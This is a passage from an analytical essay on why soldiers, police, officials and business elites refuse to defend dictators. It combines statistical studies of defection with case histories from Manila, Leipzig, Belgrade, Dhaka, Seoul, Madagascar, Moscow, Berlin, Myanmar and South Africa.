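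For an otherwise average country with very low coup risk, the predicted chance of a defection in a given year falls from 76% at a score of 3 to 14% at a score of 5. The other two rows below are calculated from Dworschak's published coefficients.

| Risk of a coup | Chance of defection with a score of 3 | Chance with a score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 76% | 14% |
| Median | 42% | 16% |
| Very high | 3% | 21% |

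The fall from 76% to 14% is an extreme case, because the coup risk in the first row is close to the lowest in the data and 3 is the lowest possible score. Few countries can have had both. Defections occurred in only 22% of the campaign-years with a record. Repressive regimes probably belong mostly in the lower rows, because the measure of coup risk takes account of a regime's legitimacy and the strength of civil society. At the median risk the predicted fall is still large, but at very high risk the prediction rises instead. Dworschak is less sure of that rise. He puts the probability that more divided forces defect more in such countries at 83%, compared with a 98% probability that they defect less where coups are very unlikely.

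Data on whether security forces defected are also missing for 336 of the 928 campaign-years. The model estimated the missing values, though Dworschak reports that his results held without those estimates. He accepts that statistical controls of this kind are a weak way to identify causes, and that the number of forces may be a poor measure of specialisation.

Still, the findings on counterbalancing and specialisation are compatible, because dividing an army need not make its soldiers disloyal. Soldiers with the training and equipment to control an uprising expect the government to win, so they have little reason to abandon it. Soldiers left poorly equipped because the ruler fears them expect the government to lose, and may not mind if it does.

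Counterbalancing may also be safer for a ruler than these studies suggest. Dworschak's data record whether any part of the security forces changed sides, not how large it was. Suppose that each unit has a 10% chance of defecting, whatever the others do. A ruler with a single army has a 10% chance of losing all of it. With five units, the chance that at least one defects is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, but the chance that three or more do is under 1%. Real units watch one another, as the garrison commanders do in the threshold model, so several may defect together. Dividing the army could still make a ruler less likely to fall, even if he suffers more defections.

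### Recruitment and pay

Soldiers are presumably less willing to shoot people from their own town or ethnic group, and well-paid soldiers have more to lose by refusing. Good figures on either effect are scarce. In Dworschak's model, countries with higher military spending had fewer defections, and he estimates a probability of about 99% that this relationship is real. But a large military budget may be spent on tanks rather than wages, and governments that can afford large budgets may be stronger in other ways.

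Soldiers also revolt over pay without objecting to repression, as mutineers in Ivory Coast did in 2017. Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl (2025) note in *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies* that researchers have established that an army's make-up affects the risk of a coup, but have paid little attention to mutinies.

The effect of recruitment on defection is hard to measure because rulers choose which troops to send. Suppose that conscripts would refuse to fire on half of all crowds, and a ruler's personal guard on one in twenty. If he sends only the guard to dangerous protests, all the recorded refusals will come from the guard, and conscripts will wrongly appear more obedient. Johnson and Margulies (2025), in *Divided loyalty*, address this by studying the decision to deploy the army as well as what soldiers do once deployed. They use records of daily events instead of treating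 each campaign as one observation.

Datasets of protest campaigns may exaggerate how readily soldiers in general will refuse orders. According to *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* (2022), security forces under a dictator's personal control are more likely to repress protests, and people are less likely to start a major nonviolent uprising against regimes that have such forces. If so, the most obedient forces are the least likely to appear in these datasets.

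### How many victories depended on refusal

The original NAVCO counts give a rough idea of how much the success of nonviolent campaigns could depend on defection. About 56 of these campaigns succeeded, and 29 of those had a large-scale defection. If all 29 governments would have survived with obedient troops, complete obedience would have cut the success rate from 53% to 25%. If all 29 would have fallen anyway, the rate would have stayed at 53%. The statistical studies don't yet show where between 25% and 53% the rate would have been.

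Even 25% could be too high. Some of the other 27 governments may have fallen because of refusals too small or quiet for Stephan and Chenoweth to count, such as a few police units letting a crowd through at the right moment. Dahl and colleagues found that nonviolent campaigns raise the likelihood of shirking but not of desertion, which makes this more than a remote possibility.

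## Cases in which soldiers and police refused

An order to stop a crowd goes from the ruler through ministers, generals and colonels to the soldiers in the street, and any of them can obstruct it. The datasets record at most that large numbers defected. Researchers need evidence from trials, inquiries and interviews to find out who obstructed an order and why. This evidence is unusually detailed for Bangladesh in August 2024 and South Korea in December 2024. The refusals in the Philippines in 1986, Leipzig in 1989, Serbia in 2000 and Madagascar in 2025 are useful comparisons, although much of the testimony about motives comes from people who ended up on the winning side and had reason to make themselves look good.

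### Senior officers and the ranks

Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, describe three options for soldiers ordered to suppress mass unrest. They can exit, by staying in their barracks or going into exile; resist, by fighting for the challenger or staging a coup; or stay loyal and use force to defend the regime. Albrecht and Ohl, who did fieldwork on Bahrain, Yemen and Syria, argue that earlier accounts often ignored the effects of hierarchy and so could not explain why armies behaved so differently.

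A general deciding whether to obey has to judge whether the regime will survive and what a new government would do with him, and he can talk to the opposition first. A private usually has nothing to offer the opposition and no way to learn what the general thinks, and he has to decide whether to shoot the people in front of him while his sergeant watches.

In a paper on the Arab Spring, Silverman models a military's response to an uprising as two steps. The military leadership first tries to retain, replace or remove the regime, and the ranks then accept its decision or defect. Yemen in 2011 fits this order. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, General Ali Mohsen joined the uprising, members of his division followed him, and they fought troops commanded mainly by the president's son.

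But a general who expects his troops to disobey has less choice than he does in the model. He may declare the army neutral to avoid giving an order that would reveal he no longer controls it. In that case the soldiers have determined what the army does, although the public hears only from the general.

### Manila, Leipzig and Belgrade

In the Philippines, the refusal began among senior officials. Younger officers around the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, had been planning a coup against Ferdinand Marcos, whom they resented for promoting favourites and keeping old generals past retirement. When Marcos's men discovered the plot, Enrile expected to be arrested. On 22 February 1986 he and the vice chief of staff, Fidel Ramos, barricaded themselves in two military camps and declared that they no longer supported Marcos. Resentment over promotions and fear of punishment had turned these men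 against Marcos before anyone ordered them to shoot at a crowd.

The marines Marcos sent against the rebels were not part of the plot. On 23 February they stopped their armoured vehicles in front of the civilians who had come to protect the camps, and turned back. The next day a marine colonel with artillery aimed at the rebels received repeated orders to fire, but kept answering that he was still positioning his guns. A helicopter wing that could have attacked the rebels landed in their camp and joined them. Marcos left the country on 25 February.

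In Albrecht and Ohl's terms, Enrile, Ramos and the pilots resisted. The colonel is harder to classify because he shirked. He never joined the rebels or openly refused, but Marcos could not use the colonel's guns. Exit is the closest of the three options, although he stayed at his post.

Security forces in Leipzig received no order to shoot on the decisive evening of 9 October 1989. About 70,000 people joined that day's Monday demonstration, and several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting for them. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the Communist Party in the city, telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, for instructions. Krenz said he would call back. While Hackenberg waited, the crowd became too large to stop without shooting, and the local leadership pulled its forces back. Krenz called to approve the withdrawal when the march was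 almost over, and later claimed credit for the peaceful outcome. The Politburo removed Erich Honecker, the East German leader, eight days after the march.

Hackenberg had spent his career in the party and had no known sympathy for the marchers. He may have recoiled from a massacre or been unwilling to take the blame for one that nobody in Berlin would authorise, and his conduct that evening fits both explanations. The militiamen had closer ties to the crowd. They worked in the same factories as many of the marchers, and some had not reported for duty.

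The most important refusal in Serbia was negotiated in advance. Slobodan Milošević lost the presidential election of September 2000 and insisted on a second round. The night before a mass rally on 5 October, the opposition politician Zoran Djindjić met Milorad Ulemek, commander of the secret police's special operations unit, who promised not to intervene if the crowd left his men alone. The next day the police fired tear gas and then gave up the parliament building. Ulemek's unit drove into the city without attacking anyone, the army stayed in its barracks, and Milošević conceded on 6 October.

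Ulemek probably made his choice because he expected the opposition to win and hoped the next government would leave his unit alone. Moral reluctance is not a convincing motive, because the unit had fought in the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo and its members had carried out political murders for Milošević's secret police. Ulemek resembles Paine's professional general, who stands aside because he expects to keep his army. The unit did survive the change of government. In March 2003 its members assassinated Djindjić, who had become prime minister, and a court later convicted Ulemek of organising the murder.

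### Bangladesh, August 2024

Sheikh Hasina's government used police, paramilitary forces and soldiers against protests that students had started in July 2024. The UN human rights office's *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025) estimates that as many as 1,400 people died between 15 July and 5 August. Its investigators held more than 230 interviews with victims and other witnesses, and 36 with people from the government, the security forces and political parties. The army did not grant the meetings or provide the written information they requested, but some serving officers testified.

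Those officers said that many junior and mid-level officers were reluctant to shoot from the start of the army's deployment on 20 July. Soldiers still fired into crowds at two places in Dhaka that day, and elsewhere they shielded police who were shooting. One mid-level commander obeyed his superiors by telling his subordinates to shoot only at "miscreants", a word so vague that junior officers could interpret it narrowly and choose not to shoot.

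On 3 August the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met officers in the main auditorium of army headquarters, and others joined online. Several officers stood up and told him that they did not want to shoot at their compatriots. In a threshold model, the setting matters as much as the message, because officers who meant to disobey now knew that others would too. If the general had asked for his officers' views in confidence, he would have learned the same thing without the officers learning it about one another.

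Accounts differ on what the general did next. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate*, a Reuters report (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024), describes an online meeting on the evening of 4 August at which he and his generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. According to the report, he then told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown she wanted. In the UN account, he and other security chiefs assured her at her residence late that evening that Dhaka could be held. They agreed on a plan for the army and the border guards to block the next day's march, by force if necessary. He did not tell her until late the next morning that the army could not keep the crowd away from her residence.

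He may have changed his mind overnight, or promised Hasina something he had already decided not to do. The sources also had different interests. Two serving army officers told Reuters about the generals' decision within days of Hasina's fall, when the army had a strong reason to present itself as the people's protector. The UN account relies on senior officials, some of whom had served her government and may have wanted the army to share the blame.

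On 5 August hundreds of thousands of people marched on central Dhaka. The army and the border guards mostly stood aside. One official said the border guards let 10,000 to 15,000 people an hour through entry points they were supposed to control. The police kept shooting, and close to 400 people died that day. A police commander told the UN investigators that the army had realised early that day that Hasina's rule was over, while the police had not and were still defending her government. But at about 11.30 a.m. a line of soldiers fired on peaceful protesters outside a shopping centre and shot a man in the head. Hasina left by military helicopter at about 2 p.m.

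The police were willing to kill hundreds of people for Hasina, but that was not enough to keep her in power. Two weeks before 5 August, in a video that OHCHR authenticated, a police commander told the home minister that when his men shot someone, only that person fell and the rest stayed where they were. A government facing crowds that stay put under fire needs many more armed men than it has police, so the soldiers' reluctance mattered far more on 5 August than it would have in a calmer period.

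Army officers had several motives. They said they did not want to shoot their compatriots. OHCHR also reports that some were reluctant to order shooting because soldiers implicated in human rights violations could lose their places in UN peacekeeping missions, a risk that the UN had raised with the authorities during the protests. Peacekeeping pays much better than service at home, so this fear of later punishment was also a concern about income. Three retired senior officers told Paul and colleagues that the scale of the protests and the death toll had made it untenable to support Hasina at all costs, which sounds more like a judgement about who would win. Rulers often promote relatives in the hope of loyalty, but the general stood aside even though he was related to Hasina by marriage.

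### South Korea, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22.27 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The Assembly could lift martial law by a vote, so the soldiers' task was to prevent one, and a delay of half an hour could matter. The times below come from Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, and from the Hankyoreh 21 magazine article *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026), which is based on officers' statements and court testimony.

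| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22.27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22.46 | Colonel Kim Moon-sang refuses to let special forces helicopters into Seoul's airspace, the first of three refusals |
| 23.40 | The helicopters reach the Assembly |
| 00.32–00.36 | Yoon phones Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, three times |
| 00.42 | Lee orders Colonel Cho Sung-hyun to have lawmakers dragged out |
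| About 00.43 | Cho asks Lee to reconsider |
| 01.02 | The Assembly votes to lift martial law |
| 01.04 | Fifty of Cho's men reach the Seogang Bridge, on the way to the Assembly |
| About 01.20 | Cho tells them to wait and not to enter the Assembly |

Kim's refusals probably did the most to protect the vote. They delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes, which left the special forces 82 minutes at the Assembly before the vote instead of about two hours. Kim refused because nobody would tell him clearly why the helicopters were coming. He was applying the ordinary rules of his job, and he did not need to know that he was obstructing an attempt to shut down parliament.

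Cho became much more famous. The defence ministry decorated him in 2025, citing his refusal to follow unlawful orders, and his instruction not to cross the Seogang Bridge became a symbol of the night. But by his subordinate's timing, he gave that instruction about 18 minutes after the Assembly had voted. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* puts it at around 1 a.m., still too late to have made much difference to the vote. His actions between 00.42 and 01.02 mattered more. Fifteen of his men had already climbed into the Assembly grounds, and he testified that he did not pass Lee's order on to them. He did pass on a milder order, to clear a path through the crowd if the special forces brought lawmakers out.

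Prosecutors have disagreed about whether this amounts to a refusal. A special prosecutor declined to charge Cho, reasoning that he had ended the illegal situation he helped to create and had contributed decisively to the early end of martial law. Another team indicted him for insurrection in August 2026. According to Herald Business, the team obtained evidence that Cho had told his units to leave their guns in the vehicles, take their batons and remove people from the Assembly. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports his defence that he took the deployment for an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and was deliberately passive.

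Six days after the events, Cho told prosecutors that he did not know the law but had clearly felt that he should not drag out lawmakers. On the night itself, he had given Lee a practical reason instead, saying that his men could not carry out such an operation alone and that Lee should talk to the head of the special forces. An officer who raises a practical problem can ask for a better plan without accusing his superior of a crime, as he would by objecting on moral grounds. Officers may therefore understate their moral reluctance at the time, and they may exaggerate it afterwards.

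Lee's changing testimony shows the risk of relying on a single account that an officer gives afterwards. He told prosecutors in December 2024 that Yoon had said four soldiers should go in and bring out one person each, as The Korea Times reported in *Yoon gave specific orders for martial law arrests, says army commander* (2024). In February 2025 he declined to tell the Constitutional Court whether Yoon had given such an order, according to Reuters' *South Korean military officer says he believed Yoon's martial law 'legitimate'* (2025). That May he testified that Yoon had told him to break down the door and drag people out (The Asia Business Daily's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee* called it his first such testimony in court), but he retracted this in December, according to Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2025). Lee is not the only source for the order, however. Kwak Jong-keun, who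 commanded the special forces, also testified that Yoon had told him to drag out the people inside, as The Korea Times (2025) reported.

Other officers refused as part of their ordinary work. The legal director of the military's counterintelligence command, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her colleagues objected to seizing the election commission's servers, because a lawful search requires a specified crime. A legal officer in the army's 1st Corps advised that an order connected with martial law was illegal, and according to Won the corps sent no troops, although others did. But when a major in the counterintelligence command expressed disbelief at his orders, his superior allegedly beat him severely and forced him onto a bus to the election commission, according to The Korea Times (2024).

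Many of those who held back had also followed some of their orders. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025), the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade took his troops to the Assembly but kept the live ammunition himself and told them to avoid contact with civilians. The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) reports that the brigade commander received ten years in prison. The national police chief did not carry out an order to arrest lawmakers, but he had sent officers to the Assembly's entrances, and a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

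These prison sentences could make future refusals more or less likely. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that five senior commanders received between nine and 18 years. Colonels who saw this will be slower to send troops to parliament. But an officer who has already sent them may think that he will go to prison whether he stops or not. Suppose he expects ten years if he obeys fully and the plan fails, and no punishment if it succeeds. If stopping halfway would cut the sentence to one year, he has a strong reason to stop. If he would still get eight years, his safest course may be to make sure that the plan succeeds. South Korea's Supreme Court has since eased this problem somewhat. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*, it ruled that insurrection requires a defendant to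 have been at least willing to accept that the constitutional order might be undermined, not merely aware of the possibility.

### Madagascar, October 2025

In September 2025 young people in Madagascar began protesting against water and power cuts, and the security forces killed some of them. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and supplies from a base near the capital, announced that they would not shoot their friends, brothers and sisters. They urged other units to refuse too, and escorted protesters into the city centre. President Andry Rajoelina fled. On 14 October parliament voted to impeach him, and CAPSAT's Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced that the military was taking power. He took the oath as president three days later.

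In their statement, the soldiers cited moral reluctance and their ties with the crowd, and many of them may have meant it. But CAPSAT had also mutinied in 2009 and helped bring Rajoelina to power. Its officers knew from experience that a unit without much firepower could decide who ruled if it acted while crowds filled the capital. Their refusal turned into active resistance within three days, and they gained the most from it.

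### What the motives have in common

| Case | What the refusers did | Time until the ruler lost power |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Two leaders mutinied, and loyal units did not attack them | 3 days |
| Leipzig | Local leaders pulled their forces back | 8 days |
| Serbia | A special police unit and the army stood aside | 1 day |
| Bangladesh | The army and border guards let marchers pass | Hours |
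| South Korea | Officers delayed, objected or held troops back | 11 days, until parliament suspended Yoon |
| Madagascar | An army unit joined the protesters | 3 days |

Soldiers and junior officers mentioned moral reluctance or ties to the crowd in most of these cases, but such feelings were not enough to make people refuse. Ordinary policemen near Dhaka told a journalist on 5 August that they did not want more casualties and that their superiors had forced them to deploy, but police there still shot at the marchers. The army officers who disliked shooting had an advantage over the police because they had told one another so two days earlier.

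Fear of later punishment depends on who could impose it. Bangladesh's officers could lose their peacekeeping posts even if Hasina stayed in power, because the UN decides whom it accepts. The South Korean lawyers knew that courts would review a seizure. Enrile, by contrast, feared punishment by Marcos himself. Grievances over rank started the mutiny in the Philippines, but they seem to have played little part in Leipzig or Seoul.

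The motive of siding with the likely winner is easiest to attribute to the people who moved last and had the most to lose, such as Ulemek and perhaps General Waker-uz-Zaman. Timing can help to rule it out. Colonel Kim first turned the helicopters away 19 minutes after the declaration of martial law, when nobody could have known that it would fail. The main objection to the statistical link between defection and success is that defection may be a symptom of a ruler's collapse rather than a cause. That cannot be true of refusals as early as Kim's, but the objection is much stronger for the border guards who let marchers into Dhaka on the morning of Hasina's last day.

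### Which conditions recur

In each case the ruler probably could not have stopped the crowd or the lawmakers without serious violence, and at least some of the refusers could expect to do fairly well if he failed. Orders were often vague, or nobody wanted to take responsibility for them. In the Leipzig case, Krenz postponed his answer. The commander in Bangladesh spoke of "miscreants", and a retired South Korean general told The Diplomat that officers in Seoul received broad instructions such as "occupy the National Assembly" with no rules on the use of force. Vague orders protect superiors from blame, but they also give subordinates an excuse to do less.

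The cases differed in other ways. The governments of Bangladesh and Madagascar had already killed protesters, while nobody died at the Assembly in Seoul. Marcos and Milošević had just claimed or contested an election result, but East Germany held no competitive elections. The refusers ranged from a defence minister to an air controller. Not all of the security forces had to refuse. Bangladesh's police fought to the end, and most of Madagascar's army only accepted what one unit had done.

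These six cases were chosen because somebody refused, so they can't show that any of these conditions causes refusal. The crowds in Beijing in 1989 were also huge and mostly unarmed, and many soldiers sympathised with them, yet the army cleared Tiananmen Square. If such crowds are just as common where troops obey, their presence in all six cases doesn't help explain why troops refuse. The cases can show how a refusal happened and, in Seoul, how many minutes the ruler lost because of it.

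We also can't tell from these cases whether the rulers would have survived if everyone had obeyed. The BTI Project's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator's Endgame* counted 19 cases in which military leaders decided to suppress a protest movement. The ruler lost office anyway in 12 of them, mostly because of pressure from within his own coalition. So even a willing army often fails to save a ruler, though it may delay his fall. When the military shifted its loyalty, the ruler usually left within a year.

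### Who rules afterwards

Soldiers can bring down a ruler by refusing to defend him, but their refusal does not determine who replaces him. The BTI Project found that when armies shifted their loyalty, a transition to democracy usually followed within three years, with Albania in the early 1990s and Kyrgyzstan after 2005 as the exceptions. Coups during mass protests rarely led to such a transition. The difference may partly reflect the countries where each occurs, but it also arises because an army that stages a coup has to be persuaded to give up power, while one that stands aside leaves it for others to take.

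In practice, it can be hard to separate an army's refusal to defend a ruler from a coup. After Egypt's army abandoned Hosni Mubarak in 2011, its generals put themselves in charge of the transition, took over legislative powers and influenced the new constitution, as Neu (2018) recounts. They removed the elected president in 2013. Neu (2021) argues that a coup during mass protests is more likely when a dictator has built up civilian support to depend less on the army. The protests weaken him, and officers who had been losing influence can replace him while keeping their own power.

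Of the six cases, South Korea was best protected against the refusers taking power themselves, because no officer who refused was in a position to do so. The refusers delayed particular orders, parliament voted, and the courts then removed the president. In Madagascar, no comparable institution was strong enough to take charge, and the unit that had refused to shoot protesters formed the government.

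## Spies, civil servants and business elites

Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd are only one danger to a dictator. Most dictators who lost power against their will were removed by people inside their own regimes, including officers, ministers and party officials. Dictators also depend on clerks and bankers, who cannot seize power by force but can stop doing work that a government needs.

### How dictators lose office

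The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of the leaders fell.

| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
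| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, whether or not soldiers took part. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 is one of them. Koehler and Albrecht (2019) report in *Revolutions and the Military* that the military was involved in 82.5% of the cases in Svolik's data in which rivals within the elite removed a ruler, so civilians removed the ruler without military involvement in about one in six.

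Some of these insiders may have acted only because crowds had already weakened the ruler. Koehler and Albrecht identified 77 mass uprisings against undemocratic governments between 1945 and 2014, and found that the military attempted a coup during 22 of them and succeeded every time. One of the 22 was the fall of Nicolae Ceauşescu in Romania in 1989, which Svolik counts as a popular uprising. At least three others happened after 2008, so at most 18 could be among Svolik's 205 removals by insiders. If we credited all 18 to the crowds, insiders would still account for 187 of the 303 removals, or 62%.

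Uprisings have since become a more common way for autocrats to lose power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that revolts accounted for 4% of autocrats' exits during the Cold War and 12% afterwards. The share of coups fell from about half in the 1960s and 1970s to under 10% in the last decade of the data. These seem to be shares of all exits, including peaceful ones, so they aren't directly comparable with Svolik's. Revolts accounted for one in four exits between 2010 and 2012, but that period is short and includes the Arab Spring.

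The rise may not last, either. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, traced more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016 and found that uprisings come in waves. Uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and had returned to almost the same level in the decade before 2016. Over the whole period, coups by soldiers and civilians together ended more regimes than anything else.

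Insiders are therefore the greater danger to a dictator but a weaker check on repression, because they often want to take over his police rather than disband them. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali removed Tunisia's president in 1987 and then ran his own police state for 23 years. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45% of revolts but only 10% of successful coups. Fear of his colleagues gives a dictator good reason to treat them well but much less reason to spare the public.

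Some dictators also become too strong for insiders to remove. Svolik argues that a dictator's allies can restrain him only while they could plausibly overthrow him. If he takes their power gradually, and they are never sure enough of success to rebel, he may escape that threat. Stalin, for example, ruled until he died of a stroke, and it took a foreign invasion to remove Saddam Hussein and an uprising to remove Muammar Qaddafi. Svolik thinks regular meetings of a politburo or junta help to stop a ruler from becoming this strong, because members can see early that he is breaking the rules.

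### The Stasi in 1989

By the late 1980s the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files after German reunification. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the previous estimate for informers was 174,000. East Germany had about 16 million people, or about 176 for every full-time Stasi employee and 85 for every informer.

East Germany's party leaders had demanded regular secret reports from the Stasi on the state of the country since 17 June 1953, when Soviet tanks put down a mass uprising. *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi* (Münkel 2024), an edition of the reports from autumn 1989, concludes that the Stasi had a very precise picture of the opposition, the wave of emigration and the public mood. On 11 September its analysts reported that party members hardly differed any longer from non-members. On 6 November they told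 Egon Krenz, who had replaced Erich Honecker as leader, that people believed the old leadership had lost the nation's trust for good. Senior officials in ministries and state enterprises were demanding the truth about the country's finances.

There is little sign that the leaders used this information. The analysts wrote 239 domestic reports for them in 1989, of which Honecker received 50 before his fall. His handwritten marks show that he looked at them, but Münkel found only one Politburo meeting that year whose minutes refer directly to Stasi reports. It dealt with the opposition's plans for the local elections in May. The Stasi probably had more influence than the minutes show, since its minister, Erich Mielke, also briefed Honecker alone. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a dictator is badly informed because he has appointed incompetent people. Honecker, by contrast, fell even though his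 analysts were competent, despite their ideological bias.

Mielke saw the danger too. On 31 August he asked one of his generals whether 17 June was about to break out again, according to *Dienstbesprechung zwischen Mielke und den Chefs der Bezirksverwaltungen*, a page in the Stasi Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection. The general assured him that it would not happen, because they were there to prevent it. Before the state's fortieth anniversary on 7 October, Mielke told the security forces to stop protests at the slightest sign, according to another page in the collection. Police and Stasi officers beat demonstrators in East Berlin that weekend and arrested more than a thousand people.

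The Stasi was much less useful against the 70,000 people who marched in Leipzig on 9 October. Informers can help the police find a few organisers in hiding, but these people were marching in the open. Most of the Stasi's full-time staff did work such as opening letters, tapping telephones and checking passports, and few had trained to clear a street. That would have taken the police and the army, and Soviet troops would not help. It also needed an order from the party, whose "Shield and Sword" the Stasi claimed to be, and the party never gave one.

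Mielke, who might have pressed for a crackdown, had changed sides. On 16 October he sent Krenz a report on the worsening public mood, and the next day Mielke joined the call for Honecker to resign, according to Stasi Mediathek's *Schreiben Mielkes an Krenz*. Even Honecker's closest allies went along with it. Gerhard Schürer's *Persönliche Aufzeichnungen über die Sitzung des SED-Politbüros am 17. Oktober 1989* records that Günter Mittag, who had run the economy for Honecker, supported the motion and declared that Honecker had lost the party's trust. Mittag lost his own post in the same reshuffle.

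Refusal within the Stasi seems to have played only a small part. Münkel notes that the informer network eroded quickly that autumn, but most of the full-time staff kept working. On 7 November, two days before the Berlin Wall opened, the analysts delivered their quarterly statistics on border traffic. When citizens began occupying the Stasi's offices on 4 December, starting in Erfurt, its officers were armed but did not use their weapons. The Stasi would probably have obeyed harsher orders, but East Germany's leaders were unwilling to give them.

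### Moscow, August 1991

The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 were willing to order repression. They included the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov. On 19 August they announced that they had taken over from Mikhail Gorbachev, and they sent tanks into Moscow. They commanded the army, the police and the secret police, yet the coup collapsed within three days.

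Boris Yeltsin, elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier, denounced the coup from the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect it. The plotters planned an assault for the early hours of 21 August. Paratroopers and interior ministry troops were to clear a way through the crowd so that the KGB's special forces, led by a unit called Alpha, could storm the building. Officers who had inspected the site thought they could take the building, but only by killing many people. Alpha did not attack, and later that morning Yazov ordered the troops out of the city.

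Participants have disagreed about who refused. Alpha's commander, Viktor Karpukhin, claimed credit, while some of his officers said the refusal came from them. They all gave their accounts after the coup had failed, but they also had a reason to refuse at the time. In January Alpha had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, where 14 civilians died, and the leadership in Moscow had then denied ordering the attack. Officers who remembered this had good reason not to kill hundreds of people on spoken orders from men who might also deny giving them.

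They could also present their refusal as obedience, because Yeltsin claimed authority over the forces on Russian soil. Other forces besides Alpha also held back. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, and Boris Gromov, a deputy interior minister, later said they had assured each other that their men would not move. Each man's refusal made the other's safer, as in the threshold model. The plan needed all three forces, so any one of them could have stopped it.

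### Civil servants in Berlin and Myanmar

Civil servants and workers helped defeat a coup in Germany in 1920. On 13 March General Walther von Lüttwitz sent a naval brigade of about 5,000 men into Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. The army's leading officers would not order their troops to fire on other soldiers, so the elected government fled. The Social Democrats and the trade unions called a general strike, and around 12 million people joined. Berlin lost its trams, gas, electricity and most of its water.

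Senior ministry officials refused to take Kapp's instructions. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, would not give him money without an authorised official's signature, and none would sign. Kapp could have sent soldiers to empty the vault, but they could not run the ministries. He gave up on 17 March and later fled to Sweden.

In Myanmar a much longer refusal failed to remove the army from power. The generals seized power on 1 February 2021, and hospital staff began to strike the next day. Teachers, railway workers, bank employees and officials joined them in what became the civil disobedience movement. The opposition estimated that about 400,000 of the country's roughly one million state employees had stopped work. By May the authorities had suspended more than 125,000 schoolteachers, according to a teachers' union. Banks closed, cash ran short, and the World Bank estimated that the economy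 shrank by about 18% that year. The army lost a great deal of territory in the civil war that followed, but five years after the coup it still held the capital and the largest cities.

Most of the German army had stayed out of the coup, so Kapp had only a few thousand reliable men to break a strike by millions. By 17 March even the Berlin security police wanted him to go. Myanmar's army, by contrast, stayed largely united. It killed hundreds of protesters in the first months, arrested strikers and evicted railway workers from state housing.

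The strikers in Berlin also needed much less endurance. Kapp's coup collapsed before most of them had lost a week's wages, and the officials who defied him had an elected government that was likely to return and pay them. Myanmar's generals arrested the country's elected leaders on the first morning of their coup. The leaders' colleagues formed a rival government in April, but it could not support hundreds of thousands of strikers' families for years. A clerk who can live without pay for a month might join a strike that he expects to last a week, but go back to work if it lasts six months.

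Kapp wanted to govern Germany and needed its officials to do so. Myanmar's army depended less on the civil service because it had its own hospitals, companies and housing, as well as income from gas exports. It could also tolerate empty schools for longer than the teachers could go without wages. The strike by teachers and doctors did enormous damage, but mostly to the public.

Two cases are too few to show exactly how much each difference mattered, but the army's unity probably mattered most, because it gave the generals time to outlast the strike. Events in Germany a few weeks later support this. Workers in the Ruhr who had armed themselves against the coup continued their revolt, and the restored government sent in troops, including units that had sided with Kapp. This time the troops obeyed and killed more than a thousand people.

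### Banks and businesses in South Africa

Business owners usually defect out of self-interest, and rarely because protesters have shamed them. Bhargava and Hanbury summarize Chenoweth as saying that movements sometimes win over a regime's supporters through moral appeals, but more often by changing what is in the supporters' interest. South Africa in the 1980s is an example.

In July 1985 President P. W. Botha's government declared a state of emergency to put down unrest in the black townships. At the end of that month Chase Manhattan, an American bank, stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. South Africa owed foreigners about $24 billion, of which some $14 billion was due within a year, so it depended on banks to keep lending. Once one large bank had stopped, the others had reason to demand repayment quickly, because the last to ask might not be paid. Botha made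 matters worse in August with a speech that disappointed hopes of reform. The rand fell to a record low, and his government closed the currency and stock markets and suspended most repayments.

Chase's chairman said the bank had been protecting its own assets, not trying to change South Africa. Campaigners in the United States had been pressing banks and universities to cut their ties for years, but the unrest itself made lending look risky, whatever a banker thought of apartheid. The best-known American sanctions can't have caused the debt crisis, because Congress did not pass them until October 1986. They later limited new investment and trade, which made it harder for South Africa to recover.

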